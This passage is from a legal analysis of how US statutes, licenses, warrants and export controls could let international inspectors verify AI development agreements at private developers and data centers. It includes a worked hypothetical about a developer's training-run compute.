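The government's strongest authority is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). The Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property when it gave union organizers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the majority added that the government may generally require a business to allow reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a license, if the condition is connected to the risk the business creates and roughly proportionate to it. Its examples included the inspection power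 in section 161o of the Atomic Energy Act, one of the provisions the NRC had cited as authority for Part 75.

An AI license that required safety inspections would fit this description well. But the passage concerns compensation under the Fifth Amendment and does not decide whether a search is reasonable under the Fourth. It also refers to health and safety, so inspections meant mainly to reassure other countries would be further from the Court's examples.

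Some states have avoided the problem by requiring a license without requiring consent to inspection. Colorado and Iowa license boarding kennels, but if the owner refuses entry, the inspector must get an administrative warrant.

### Trade secrets as property

An inspector who learned how a company trains its models could destroy much of the company's value by telling a competitor. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation.

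Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data in order to register its pesticides. It objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
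|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and disclose the data | No |

An AI licensing law that clearly announced inspections would weaken a later claim for compensation, because developers would know the terms before they applied. But Congress would probably also want to promise secrecy so that companies would cooperate, and that promise would make the government more likely to owe compensation if it let a secret leak.

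Showing a secret to an inspector is less serious than publishing it. In *Monsanto* the harm came from disclosure and from use that helped competitors. If an inspector has a duty to keep the secret and does so, the secret retains nearly all of its value to the company. If a foreign inspector broke that duty and ignored American courts, the company could argue, as Rotunda did for chemical plants, that the US government should pay because it had let the inspector in. *Monsanto* does not settle whether letting the inspector in is enough to make the government liable.

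A developer could also deny that *Monsanto*'s bargain applies to it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers had to give up part of their crop. The majority explained that *Monsanto* had involved dangerous pesticides, while raisins are "a healthy snack". A court would have to decide whether an advanced AI model is more like the pesticides or the raisins. Evidence that AI is dangerous would help the government on this question, as it would in justifying inspection without a warrant.

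An industry's history of regulation also affects claims for compensation. In *Richards*, the gun dealers sought compensation for the cost of their cameras, about $17,000. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim partly because people who enter a heavily regulated trade cannot reasonably expect the rules to stay the same. AI developers built their businesses under few specific rules, so for now they have a better argument for compensation.

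Even a company with a good claim for compensation probably could not keep inspectors out. The Court held in *Monsanto* that a company cannot block a taking for a lawful public use if it can sue the government for payment afterward. If a leading AI company's training methods reached a competitor, that payment could run to billions of dollars.

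## 2023 to 2026: proposals for international AI inspection and the laws they could attach to

US AI developers hold no federal license that could carry an inspection duty, and courts would probably treat them as ordinary businesses until a detailed law changed that. Some proposals for international AI oversight would have the developer's own government inspect the company and an international body check how well the government does so. Others would send in officials of an international agency or a rival government, who could enter an American company only if US law required it to admit them or its managers agreed.

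### National regulators as the inspectors

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organization would check whether the country's rules met an international standard and whether its regulator could enforce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization already similarly audits how governments supervise their airlines.

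The proposal sketches national licenses for models, companies and data centers:

- A developer would need a license for any model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ computing operations, and would have to describe the project to the regulator before building it.
- A company that trains large models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- The operator of a large data center, for example one with more than 1,000 specialized chips, could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

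Certified countries would enforce the system by refusing goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. To get a certificate, a country might have to write these restrictions into its own law. Aviation has a precedent, since the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country does not meet international standards.

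Trager and colleagues proposed keeping international staff out of the leading companies because they thought trade secrets would probably leak if an international body scrutinized those companies. The main exception is for countries that cannot afford their own regulator. They could ask the international body to monitor their companies directly, but their own governments would still impose any penalties. Countries could also make international monitoring of companies a condition of trade, though the proposal warns that this would be controversial.

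American officials would inspect American companies, so the United States would face only the ordinary question of what its own regulators may do. But the proposal assumes that countries with advanced AI will have started to regulate it, probably through licensing or a close substitute. More than three years later, the United States has no federal licensing law for AI, so it could not get a certificate under these standards. Other countries could in theory respond by refusing American AI products, but few seem likely to do so while American companies make many of the best models.

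*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also starts with national rules. These could include approval before a company trains a model, reports on how data centers use their chips, and a further check before the model is released. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor the national systems. A separate agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would build on existing export controls to control the spread of advanced chips.

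*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require audits of developers above a computing threshold, covering their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to test AI, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

A pause order from such a network would not automatically bind an American company. Under *Medellin*, the treaty would have to be self-executing or Congress would have to pass a law to carry it out. That law could authorize an American agency to issue the order at the network's request. The NRC does something similar for the IAEA when it turns the terms of a facility attachment into duties for a licensee.

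### Inspectors from an international agency

The most detailed plan for international inspectors is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence and set up an International Superintelligence Agency to verify the ban. Its drafters describe it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

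Countries would have to move every sizable group of AI chips into facilities they had declared to the agency. The limit is low, equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agency would monitor these facilities continuously, possibly using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use.

It could also conduct challenge inspections at other sites. A majority of its 15-member Executive Council would have to approve each one, and no country would face more than 20 a year unless the Council changed the limit. The country where the site is located would have to grant access within 24 hours. During that time, officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site.

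Article IX of the draft requires each country to create or empower an agency to deter banned research, and to pass whatever laws it needs to punish the researchers. It also lets the international agency place auditors inside high-risk organizations, including former AI research organizations. Governments must "assist in the implementation", but the article does not require them to pass laws making those organizations admit the auditors.

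The article on challenge inspections has a similar gap. It puts the duty of access on "the nation in which the site is present" and does not mention the owner's consent or a warrant. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no clause on a government's constitutional obligations. If an American judge refused a warrant, or took more than a day to issue one, the United States would break the treaty.

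Negotiators could fix this fairly easily by adding the clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention and a duty to pass laws on access. Inspecting people as they leave a site would be harder to reconcile with American practice, since the 1998 law on chemical inspections prohibits it.

### American and Chinese inspectors inside companies

The guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection" to verify an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each country would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything.

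The commentary argues that human inspectors could verify an agreement now, though many experts want to wait for technology that could do so without exposing secrets. It says the two governments can already steal much of what the inspectors would see, so exchanging inspectors would reveal little more. On this view, a global slowdown is "just a question of political will".

The commentary does not discuss what law would require a private company to admit the inspectors. It compares them to inspectors who question staff at nuclear power plants and banks, but those businesses operate under licenses or charters that subject them to government inspection. It also cites the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's military bases, which the governments owned and could open without a private owner's consent.

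A closer precedent is a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private American company. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University. But Hercules made rocket motors for the US military, its main customer, and so had strong reasons to cooperate. Checking trucks was also much less intrusive than reading a company's internal messages.

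In the United States, Whole-Lab Inspection would need a statute with unusual terms. The chemical and nuclear laws provide for inspectors from international organizations and let the government reject individual inspectors. The new law would have to let Chinese government employees into companies that the US government wants to protect from Chinese spying. It would also have to give them access for months or years, much longer than the periodic visits that the Supreme Court approved for mines and junkyards.

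According to the commentary, the government could quickly impose inspections at home after a political shock. Congress can act fast in an emergency, but it took years to pass the laws on chemical inspections and complementary access.

### Verification without entry

Some checks on AI companies do not require anyone to enter a building. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, matched 24 tools that the IAEA uses to possible equivalents for AI and rated how feasible each would be. The paper discusses three in detail:

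| IAEA tool | Possible equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A shared database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports from governments | Extra reports from developers on incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemized lists of nuclear material | Confidential lists of all the hardware in a data center | Low |

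The database rates highly because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. The hardware lists rate poorly because, in Krawec's view, they need a central body "with the power to compel AI developers" to supply them.

The IAEA cannot require American plants to submit the lists, so it relies on the NRC to do so. Congress could likewise order developers to report their chips to an American agency, which could later pass the reports to an international body. This would still be politically difficult, but Congress could pass the law before the international body exists.

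In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues look for checks that both countries might accept. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They do not propose a particular legal arrangement. They write that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussions with public authorities and the industry.

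The same month, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that it is possible to constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An American company's duty to undergo such an audit would still have to come from a statute, a license or a contract.

### The September 2026 call and the governments that stayed out

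In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in asking for tighter control of the most advanced AI models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain. The statement came a day before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI.

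*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published in 2026, calls on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks, but does not call on governments to pass laws requiring either. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. It does not include a right of inspection or mention national law.

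Two months later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, with independent third-party evaluation. Developers also promised to support outside evaluations "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". The declaration leaves oversight of companies to national governments and does not propose an international inspectorate.

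| Government | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
| China | No | No |
| India | No | No |
| Britain | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |

Britain's absence from the September call may be weak evidence of its views, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The absence of the United States and China matters more, because an inspection system without either country would miss most of the leading developers.

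The US government has chosen voluntary commitments by companies. After a meeting with President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep to self-regulation for the major developers. Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Declaration.

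China has shown interest in international AI organizations, but not in ones that inspect. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organization as a forum for coordinating development and rules. The paper by Shih and colleagues shows that scholars in the two countries can discuss verification together, but it does not commit either government.

### The June 2026 executive order

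In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

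The order is therefore a poor basis for a duty to admit inspectors. A president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies, and this framework asks only for their cooperation. Companies that cooperate give access to the US government, not to a foreign or international body. The government could invite an international body to join the tests, but any company could refuse. Other countries would have trouble relying on the results. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

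The government has had stronger powers available under an older statute, the Defense Production Act. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers report on very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act also lets the government inspect companies' premises when it needs information to administer the Act. But the Act was meant to secure supplies for national defense, Congress has to renew most of it periodically, and it does not provide for international inspectors.

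Congress could also add access for international inspectors to a federal AI framework. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the June order came out in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint for such a framework, and alongside a draft of the bipartisan Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, overseen by a federal agency, that supervises American securities brokers. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, and its rules require them to open their records to its examiners.

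An AI body similar to FINRA could require its members to admit international inspectors. If developers had to join in order to operate, membership would work much like a license. Courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body not bound by the Fourth Amendment, but they might decide otherwise about an AI body if the government used it to carry out a treaty.

### Export controls as a license

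On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models became available again on July 1. In a reply to parliament, a Dutch state secretary, Aerdts (2026), confirmed that all users had lost access and agreed that Europeans had lost it because of a domestic American decision that they had no say in and no right to appeal.

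Lawfare called the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It is probably the closest thing in current US law to the permission a nuclear plant needs. The Commerce Department can require a license to export controlled technology and can attach conditions to the license. In principle, it could require a developer to admit certain inspectors as a condition of selling abroad, and leading developers can't easily do without their foreign customers. The department's staff have experience of such visits because they escort OPCW inspectors around American chemical plants.

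The main weakness is that export law controls where technology goes, not how a company develops it. A developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use in the United States might not need a license. It might need one if it employed foreign researchers, because showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export.

Under that rule, a visit by a foreign inspector could itself count as an export, so the Commerce Department would have to license or exempt it. This should not be a serious obstacle, because the department's regulations already contain exceptions for some transfers to the IAEA and the OPCW for inspections.

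A company could still argue that Congress never intended export licenses to be used to gain access to its offices. The Commerce Department would need to find authority in export law comparable to what the Atomic Energy Act gave the NRC, and it has no international agreement on AI inspections to carry out. An administration could also lift the controls as suddenly as it imposed them, which would end the license condition.

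### California's transparency law

States have moved ahead of Congress in regulating advanced AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

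The law gives no one the right to enter a developer's premises. The frameworks that companies publish under it could show an international body what each company has promised to do, but the body would need some other power to check compliance. A state could go further and require independent audits. The auditor would then have access under state law and could share its findings with an international body if the law allowed it.

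A US state would find it much harder to admit international inspectors itself. The Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because it interfered with the President's foreign policy. A California law that invited international inspectors into AI companies while the federal government opposed this would probably meet the same objection.

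State regulation could be more useful if Congress left the licensing of AI developers to states but added a federal duty to admit international inspectors. Part 75 imposes a similar duty on companies with licenses from Agreement States.

### Auditors hired by the companies

In December 2026, the six companies in the White House accord agreed on deadlines for their commitments. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31. By the end of January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

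Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". An auditor's right to enter the company would therefore come from a contract between them, which could include almost any terms, such as access for foreign experts or a duty to send the audit results to an international body. But the company would be agreeing to those terms voluntarily, and could usually end the contract or decline to renew it.

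In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would bring outside evaluators into its offices and give them desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings, including what access the company had refused them, without Anthropic's editorial control. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman soon expressed support for the plan. Ough also recalls that OpenAI set up a safety unit with some fanfare in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

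Future inspectors could learn from these arrangements. A company that already has outsiders working in its offices has had to decide what they may read and how to protect its secrets, and an international team could start from those rules. The right to publish refusals would also make it embarrassing for a company to shut evaluators out. However, the arrangements would not oblige a company that changed its mind to admit anyone.

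The government could make such a promise harder to withdraw by putting it in its own contracts. Relying on *Zap*, a federal agency that buys AI services could ask for access by international inspectors, and procurement law's ban on such bargains would not apply to AI. The clause would bind only developers that wanted to sell to the government, and a court might object if the inspections had little to do with what the government was buying.

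### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already gives officials outside the United States some power over American developers. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, wherever they are based. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. Under the Act as adopted, its enforcement powers over these models apply from August 2026.

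The AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to determine whether the company complies if its documents do not settle this. To do so, the Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

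The articles on evaluating these models provide for access to the model but not to the developer's offices. Even if they covered offices, European officials could not enforce a right of entry in California without American cooperation. The Commission has much stronger powers over nuclear plants under the Euratom Treaty.

The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The Commission could perhaps choose experts who also worked with an international body, but they would be acting for the Commission and would have to keep the company's secrets. The Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable confidentiality arrangements, though a new international organization would probably need its own agreement.

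American developers can avoid the AI Office only by giving up the European market. Trager and colleagues wanted to use the same kind of commercial pressure on countries. The European Union could use it directly on companies by amending the Act to make international inspection a condition of selling advanced models in Europe. That condition would apply to American developers selling there even if Congress had passed no law on the subject. The US government could still block inspectors' visits, for example by using export controls to stop a company from showing its technology to foreigners.

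## Both models applied to a private AI developer

An inspector checking an AI agreement would mostly examine computer chips, records of what the chips did, and the models they produced, and would have little to weigh or sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two tasks: confirming that declared computing was what the company claimed, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing on a similar scale. The paper focuses on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

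### What the inspectors would need to see

Inspectors at a data center could start by counting the AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier that inspectors can match against a declared inventory. Inspectors would also look for tampering and read the chips' activity logs, although chips would probably need new features to keep logs that outsiders could trust. At the developer's offices, inspectors would review code, check that the company had run the safety tests it promised, and interview key staff.

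A company could falsify its logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore describes "compute accounting", which resembles the uranium accounts at a fuel plant. The company records every job its chips run, and inspectors repeat a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the results match the records, the company must also show that its chips had too little time left over for a banned training run.

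Inspectors testing a model have to be sure the company has not given them a weaker one than it uses. One technique runs the test in a protected part of the chip, which accepts only code that both sides have approved and hides the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop a well-funded government from cheating.

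An agreement that restricted research would require more intrusive checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including interviews, full-time auditors inside companies, and records that companies hand over on request. An AI system could screen a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not have to read the code themselves. Scher expects companies to accept record requests more easily than full-time auditors, but considers the records weaker evidence.

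Much of the verification technology is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) judges that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could within a few years with serious effort. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. An agreement reached soon would therefore depend heavily on physical access and the law that provides it.

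Few proposals include that law. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals. Seven call for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections, but only two would require developers or users to be licensed.

### An invented training run

Suppose Alder, an American developer with offices in Seattle, rents 20,000 chips for 90 days from Birch, a cloud company with a data center in Iowa. The United States has joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations and requires companies to declare any run above 10²⁵. Alder declares one run of about 5 × 10²⁵. An international AI body wants to confirm the size of that run and check that Alder did not train a second large model on the same chips.

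The chips were available for 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours. Alder accounts for them as follows:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 36.0 million |
| Small experiments | 4.0 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 2.0 million |
| Unexplained | 1.2 million |

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip-hour is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The declared run then comes to 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which agrees with Alder's declaration. The unexplained hours amount to only 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for a second run that Alder would have had to declare. Adding the hours for small experiments brings the figure to 7.5 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold.

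This depends on the speed of the chips. If Birch had installed faster chips that each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the same 43.2 million hours could have produced 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the agreement allows. The inspectors therefore want to see which chips are in Iowa, read the power and network records there, rerun parts of the training, and question engineers in Seattle.

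### The request under a licensing law

In the first scenario, Congress requires a federal license for developers of large models and for operators of large data centers, and the licensing agency's rules copy Part 75. The international body sends its request to the State Department, which passes it to the agency. The agency confirms the inspectors' names and dates and notifies Alder and Birch in writing.

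Neither company may refuse an inspection. If Alder's chief engineer is away, or the visit would interrupt Birch's work for other customers, the company can ask the agency for a different date but cannot postpone the visit on its own. The inspectors can enter without a judge first making any finding.

A document like a nuclear plant's facility attachment determines what the inspectors see. The government and the international body would have negotiated it earlier, with comments from the companies. In Iowa it might list the rows of chips, the power meters and the cables to the outside world. In Seattle it might list the training logs and the job titles of the engineers whom inspectors may interview.

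Part 75 lets a fuel company propose a boundary around a secret process, so that inspectors check only what crosses it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a data center. A device would record all traffic in and out as "hashes", short codes that identify data without revealing it. Alder would later have to show that its declared jobs match the hashes. That could let inspectors check for undeclared work without seeing the weights.

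If Birch turned the team away, the agency could order it to comply, fine it, ask a court for an injunction, or suspend its license. Birch would probably argue in court that AI is not a closely regulated industry, so the inspectors needed a warrant. In the law's early years Birch might well win, and a statute that relied only on licenses would then leave the inspectors with no way to enter.

### The same request under a warrant law

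Now assume that Congress has passed a statute modeled on the 1998 chemical weapons act instead of creating licenses. Companies must declare large training runs, and the Commerce Department handles inspections. The international body notifies the US National Authority, which sends written notice to the people in charge of both premises. Officials then ask each company for consent.

Suppose Birch agrees and Alder refuses. The team can start counting chips in Iowa, while the Commerce Department asks a federal judge for an administrative warrant for the Seattle offices. Alder has no right to take part. Adapted to AI, the U.S. Code's requirements would have the government show that:

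- the agreement is in force and Alder had to declare the run;
- the purpose of the visit is to check that declaration;
- the international body selected Alder by the agreed procedure;
- the visit falls within any annual limit on inspections;
- the inspectors will search specified rooms, records and computers between specified dates.

If the affidavit shows all this, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, whether or not Alder's figures look suspicious. The OPCW can choose plants to inspect at random because hundreds of American sites file declarations. Only a few companies train the largest models, so it would be simpler for the agreement to require a visit after every declared run, or one visit to each developer a year.

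Birch's consent may not cover everything in its building, because Alder's logs and weights are on machines it rents from Birch. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room, and Alder could argue that the same protection applies to rented computers. The government would be wise to get a second warrant covering Alder's data in Iowa.

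Once a judge has issued the warrant, Alder breaks the law if it continues to refuse. The maximum daily fine for obstructing a chemical inspection, originally $25,000, rose to $48,119 in January 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Raises Fines Because Inflation Hits Everything*. Ten days of defiance could cost Alder $481,190. Alder paid Birch $86 million to rent the chips, at an assumed rate of $2 an hour, so these fines would hardly matter to it. The court's power to punish Alder for contempt would be a more serious threat.

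### An undeclared warehouse

Suppose a former employee tells the international body that Alder keeps another 5,000 chips in a warehouse in Nevada. A licensing law could cover the warehouse if Alder runs it. Part 75 allows special inspections of additional places when the NRC finds access necessary, and an AI agency could have the same power. But if the warehouse belongs to a company that never applied for a license, the agency has no license conditions to enforce. That company may be committing a crime by operating without a license, but officials would still need its consent or a warrant to look inside.

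Under a law modeled on the 1998 Act, a visit to the warehouse would be a challenge inspection, and the government would need a criminal search warrant if the owner refused. A detailed statement from the former employee, backed by electricity bills and delivery records, might establish probable cause, but an anonymous tip probably would not. Congress could make a warrant easier to get by copying the 2006 nuclear law, which requires only an administrative warrant even when the inspectors suspect a false declaration. The government would still need specific evidence.

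Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. In the United States, a federal judge would almost certainly have to issue the warrant as well. Scher also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for short-notice inspections with "no right of refusal". That phrase describes the obligation between governments, not the owner's position under American law.

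Inspectors may find it harder to locate a data center than to get into it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of them.

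Research projects can be even smaller. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors would probably learn of such a project only if somebody reported it.

### A cloud company without a license

If Congress licensed developers but not data centers, the agency could make Alder open its offices and hand over its logs, but Birch would not have to admit anyone. The agency could forbid Alder to train models on chips whose owner had not agreed to inspections, which would give Birch a commercial reason to sign an agreement. If Birch later broke the agreement, Alder could sue or take its business elsewhere, and the agency could act against Alder, but the inspectors would still have no access to the data center.

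The warrant model suits this case better because it works for any building, whoever owns it. The judge would need to know that the declared run took place in Iowa, but wouldn't need to know whether Birch holds a license.

### Research records and interviews

Suppose the inspectors think some of Alder's 4 million hours of experiments tested a banned training method, and ask for its unpublished research. The 1998 Act excludes research data "unless required by the Convention", so if an AI law copied the Act, whether Alder had to hand over the research would depend on the AI agreement. If the agreement only limited the size of training runs, Alder could reasonably withhold its notebooks and offer totals of computing time. If the agreement banned certain research, inspectors could claim that it required access to Alder's research data, and the exclusion would protect very little.

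Part 75 has no general exclusion for research. But in an ordinary inspection, the records open to inspectors are mainly the accounting and operating records that the rules require the company to keep. An AI agency that followed this approach would have to list experiment logs in its rules beforehand to make sure inspectors could see them in ordinary inspections.

Under either model, the law could require Alder to make engineers available for interviews, but an engineer who feared prosecution could refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment. Other engineers might fear their employer. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. An American law could also prohibit employers from punishing employees for what they tell inspectors.

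### A stay of six months

Suppose the international body wants to keep two inspectors in Alder's offices for the six months of its next training run. The warrant model suits this badly. A chemical inspection warrant must state the latest time the inspection can end, and the visit may not exceed the treaty's time limits unless the owner or manager agrees. An AI agreement could set a longer limit, but a judge would probably want a stronger reason to let inspectors spend six months among a company's engineers than to let them check records for a few days.

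The license model has an American precedent. The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes. Under the *Inspections* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant must give them the same access its regular employees have, and its staff may not announce their arrival unless the inspectors ask them to. These inspectors are American, however, and the NRC authorizes IAEA inspectors only for specified dates, although IAEA inspectors can leave cameras and seals behind.

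An AI agency could place its own resident inspectors at Alder and admit international inspectors to work with them for renewable periods. Whether a court would accept this without a warrant again depends on whether it considers AI a closely regulated industry.

### How the two models compare

| | License model | Warrant model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal prerequisites | A licensing law, an agency to run it, and inspection rules | A law on declarations and inspections |
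| Speed | As soon as the agreed notice period ends | The same with consent; otherwise a delay for the judge, probably longer if the government must show probable cause |
| Reach | License holders and places they control | Any premises, if the government can meet the test for a warrant |
| Scope | Places and records listed in advance; can include equipment left on site and long stays | Places, items and dates in the warrant |
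| Secrecy | The company can negotiate protections before any visit | Exclusions in the statute and limits in the warrant |
| Sanctions | Orders, fines, injunctions and loss of the license | Fines, prosecution and possibly contempt, normally only after a judge has issued a warrant |
| Exposure to court challenge | High until courts accept AI as closely regulated | Low for routine visits; higher for visits based on suspicion |

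The difference in legal prerequisites may decide which model Congress can adopt first. Before a license could require AI developers to admit foreign inspectors, Congress would have to settle which AI models need permission, who grants it, on what grounds the agency can refuse, and what happens to AI models already in use. These are disputes about regulating AI in general.

A warrant law avoids most of those disputes. It must set a threshold for declarations, a method for selecting sites to inspect and limits on each visit, but it doesn't require anyone to get the government's permission to train a model. Congress passed such a law for chemical plants without licensing the industry.

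### Licenses for declared developers, warrants for everyone else

Congress could combine the models by licensing developers that train above the declaration threshold, along with the data centers they use, and relying on consent or a warrant everywhere else. The NRC and the Commerce Department already divide nuclear sites by license status under the Additional Protocol. Confusion followed because one law let all owners refuse inspection while the NRC's rule required licensees to admit inspectors. To avoid the same confusion, an AI law should state explicitly that a licensee may not refuse.

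In the invented case, Alder and Birch would have to admit the team, and Alder's license could also provide for the six-month stay. The government would seek a warrant for the Nevada warehouse if an unlicensed company owned it. If Birch were too small to need a license, officials would ask for its consent and go to a judge if it refused.

The combination would also give Alder's lawyers a new argument. Under *Burger*, the government must show that inspections without warrants are necessary. Alder could ask why Congress considers warrants adequate for a secret warehouse, where concealment is more likely, but not for a licensed office. The government could reply that repeated warrants would be impractical for licensees, who face frequent visits and continuous monitoring. That is a good answer for resident inspectors but a weak one for a single visit announced a week ahead.

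Congress could let the government seek an administrative warrant against a licensee too, so that inspections could continue if a court struck down entry without a warrant. In the first years, the agency might choose to get a warrant whenever a licensee objected. This would slow inspections somewhat, but the agency would collect the evidence of refusals and delays that the Tenth Circuit asked Kansas to produce.

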